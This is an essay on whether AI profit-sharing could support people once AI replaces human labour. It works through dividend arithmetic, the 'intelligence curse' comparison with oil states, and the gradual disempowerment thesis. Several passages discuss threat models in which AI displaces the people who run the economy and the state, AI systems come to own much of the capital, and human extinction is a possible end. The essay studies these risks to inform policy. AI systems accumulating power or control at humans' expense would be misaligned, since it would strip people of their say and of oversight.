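Suppose the United States paid an AI dividend by dividing a quarter of all AI profits equally among its residents. The largest such profit so far belongs to the chip designer Nvidia, which reported about $120 billion for the year to January 2026. A quarter of that is $30 billion. The Census Bureau counts about 342 million residents, so each would get about $88 a year. Even if profits have doubled since then, each would get only about $175.

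Suppose AI does all the work. The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts American output at about $30 trillion a year. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts the share that pays for labour at around 60%, or $18 trillion. If machines did the same work for a third of the cost and prices stayed the same, their owners would make an extra $12 trillion in profit. A quarter of that profit, shared equally, would be $3 trillion, or about $8,800 a person. A family of four would receive about $35,000, slightly above the 2025 federal poverty guideline of $32,150, but someone living alone would be far below the single-person guideline of $15,650.

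The government would also lose the taxes that workers used to pay. Payroll taxes alone raised about $1.7 trillion in 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office. If the levy on AI profits had to replace them, $1.3 trillion would be left, or $3,800 per person. Competition between AI companies would probably push prices down, which would shrink the profits but let each dollar buy more.

Growth matters more than any of these adjustments. If output and profits rose tenfold, the same one-quarter share would pay about $88,000 a person. The tax rate would then hardly matter for avoiding poverty, unless land and energy had become too expensive.

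The calculation also covers only Americans. Divided among all 8.2 billion people in the world, $3 trillion comes to about $370 each. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones by putting cheap labour to work with imported machines, and Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or end once machines need no labour. A garment worker in Bangladesh could lose her job to a robot whose owners pay tax only in California, and she would receive none of the AI profits shared among Americans.

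### The intelligence curse

All these payments require someone with the power to collect and distribute the money. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments would lose their reason to do so. They compare an AGI economy to countries whose governments neglect their citizens because the state's income comes from oil or minerals.

If a year of schooling costs a government $10,000 and later brings in $15,000 of extra tax from a more productive worker, even a ruler who cares nothing for children gains by educating them. If AI does the work instead, the extra tax is zero, and he saves $10,000 for each year of schooling he cuts. The same goes for hospitals and for much of what governments do to keep a workforce healthy and loyal. Drago and Laine expect companies to replace people too, starting with junior staff and working up the hierarchy until some companies have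 no employees.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a similar loss could happen without any ruler intending it. They argue that the economy, the state and culture now serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to run them. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Even monstrous regimes in the past depended on human soldiers, clerks and farmers, and tended to collapse if they failed to feed them.

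As AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken together, and losing influence in one area leads to losses in others, even if nobody plans a takeover. A company that profits from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying against limits on it, or on persuading the public that the limits are foolish. Families and employers stop paying for training in skills that a machine may soon have, which makes the machine more necessary.

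Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their say over where the economy goes, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs. They think disempowerment could end in human extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence. That assumption deserves scrutiny because voters could react during any years of warning.

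### Oil states that did not neglect their citizens

The evidence for the comparison with oil is mixed. Norway found oil in 1969 and is still among the best-governed countries in the world. Its oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian, and a fiscal rule limits what the government takes from it to about 3% a year on average. Botswana found diamonds soon after independence, has held regular elections ever since, and in 2024 voted out the party that had governed it for 58 years.

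Studies of more countries reach different conclusions about how typical these countries are. Haber and Menaldo followed countries back to 1800 and found in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make governments more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over the revenue from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect on democracy depends on whether the money goes straight to the state, which is an argument for spreading ownership of AI before it becomes the main source of income.

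Norway had a working democracy and an honest civil service before it had oil, so good institutions can apparently survive a large income from natural resources. But the government still relied on Norwegians to work, to staff the police and the army, and to pay taxes, though oil replaced some of those taxes. Norway is therefore good evidence that a rich government can keep treating its citizens well, but only weak evidence that it would do so if it no longer needed them for anything.

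The Gulf monarchies come closer to that case. In Qatar roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. Citizens receive free schooling and health care and often a comfortable government job, although the state could manage without most of their labour and they have little political power. So rulers sometimes support people they don't need, but they can also withdraw that support. Since 2024 Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and many lost the benefits that came with it.

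Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that power can come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from being needed for production, so ordinary people might keep enough power to demand a say. In a comment under their essay, a member of Kulveit's team replies that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, a government would have a strong motive to keep the population small and closely watched. The commenter also argues that AI systems would end up owning much of the capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment before people did.

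Voting is a better source of protection than blackmail. Elected governments pay pensions to people who will never work again, largely because pensioners vote. Votes don't lose value when wages fall, but they depend on officials to count them honestly and on police and soldiers to accept the result. If AI systems take over those jobs, votes have the same weakness as property rights.

Drago and Laine want to protect this position by building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, giving ordinary users control of their own systems, strengthening democratic institutions, and defending against disasters that might be used as an excuse to centralise power. Better institutions would be worth having anyway. Keeping people necessary is much harder once AGI exists, because an employer who can buy a machine that works alone has little reason to buy one that needs a human worker.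 Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to steer technology permanently towards machines that need people.

### How little would be enough

A common reply is that people in a very rich economy could live on a tiny share of its output. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. Paying that to everyone alive would cost about $9 trillion a year, or roughly 4.5% of world output measured the same way. If output grew a hundredfold, it would cost 0.045%, and one generous person with a large enough fortune could pay for it alone. Nobody would need to win a political struggle over half the economy, because a little kindness from the owners or the AI systems would be enough.

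This is a good reason to doubt that low wages would cause mass starvation, as long as people or well-disposed AI systems stay in charge and food doesn't become too expensive. It gives less reason to expect that people would have more than they need to survive. A low cost also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay it. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues estimated in 2025 that cash payments could nearly end extreme poverty for about 0.3% of world output a year. Rich countries could afford that now, yet about 800 million people are still extremely poor.

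People would therefore be safer with a claim they could enforce than with a share so small that nobody would mind paying it, and they can demand one more easily while employers and governments still need them. The form of the claim matters too. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the next year the state's Supreme Court ruled that residents had no right to the full amount unless the legislature voted for it. The dividend for 2025 was $1,000. If Alaskans had owned shares in the fund themselves, the governor would have had to confiscate them, which is much harder. But some residents would have sold their shares long ago, and their children would now get nothing.
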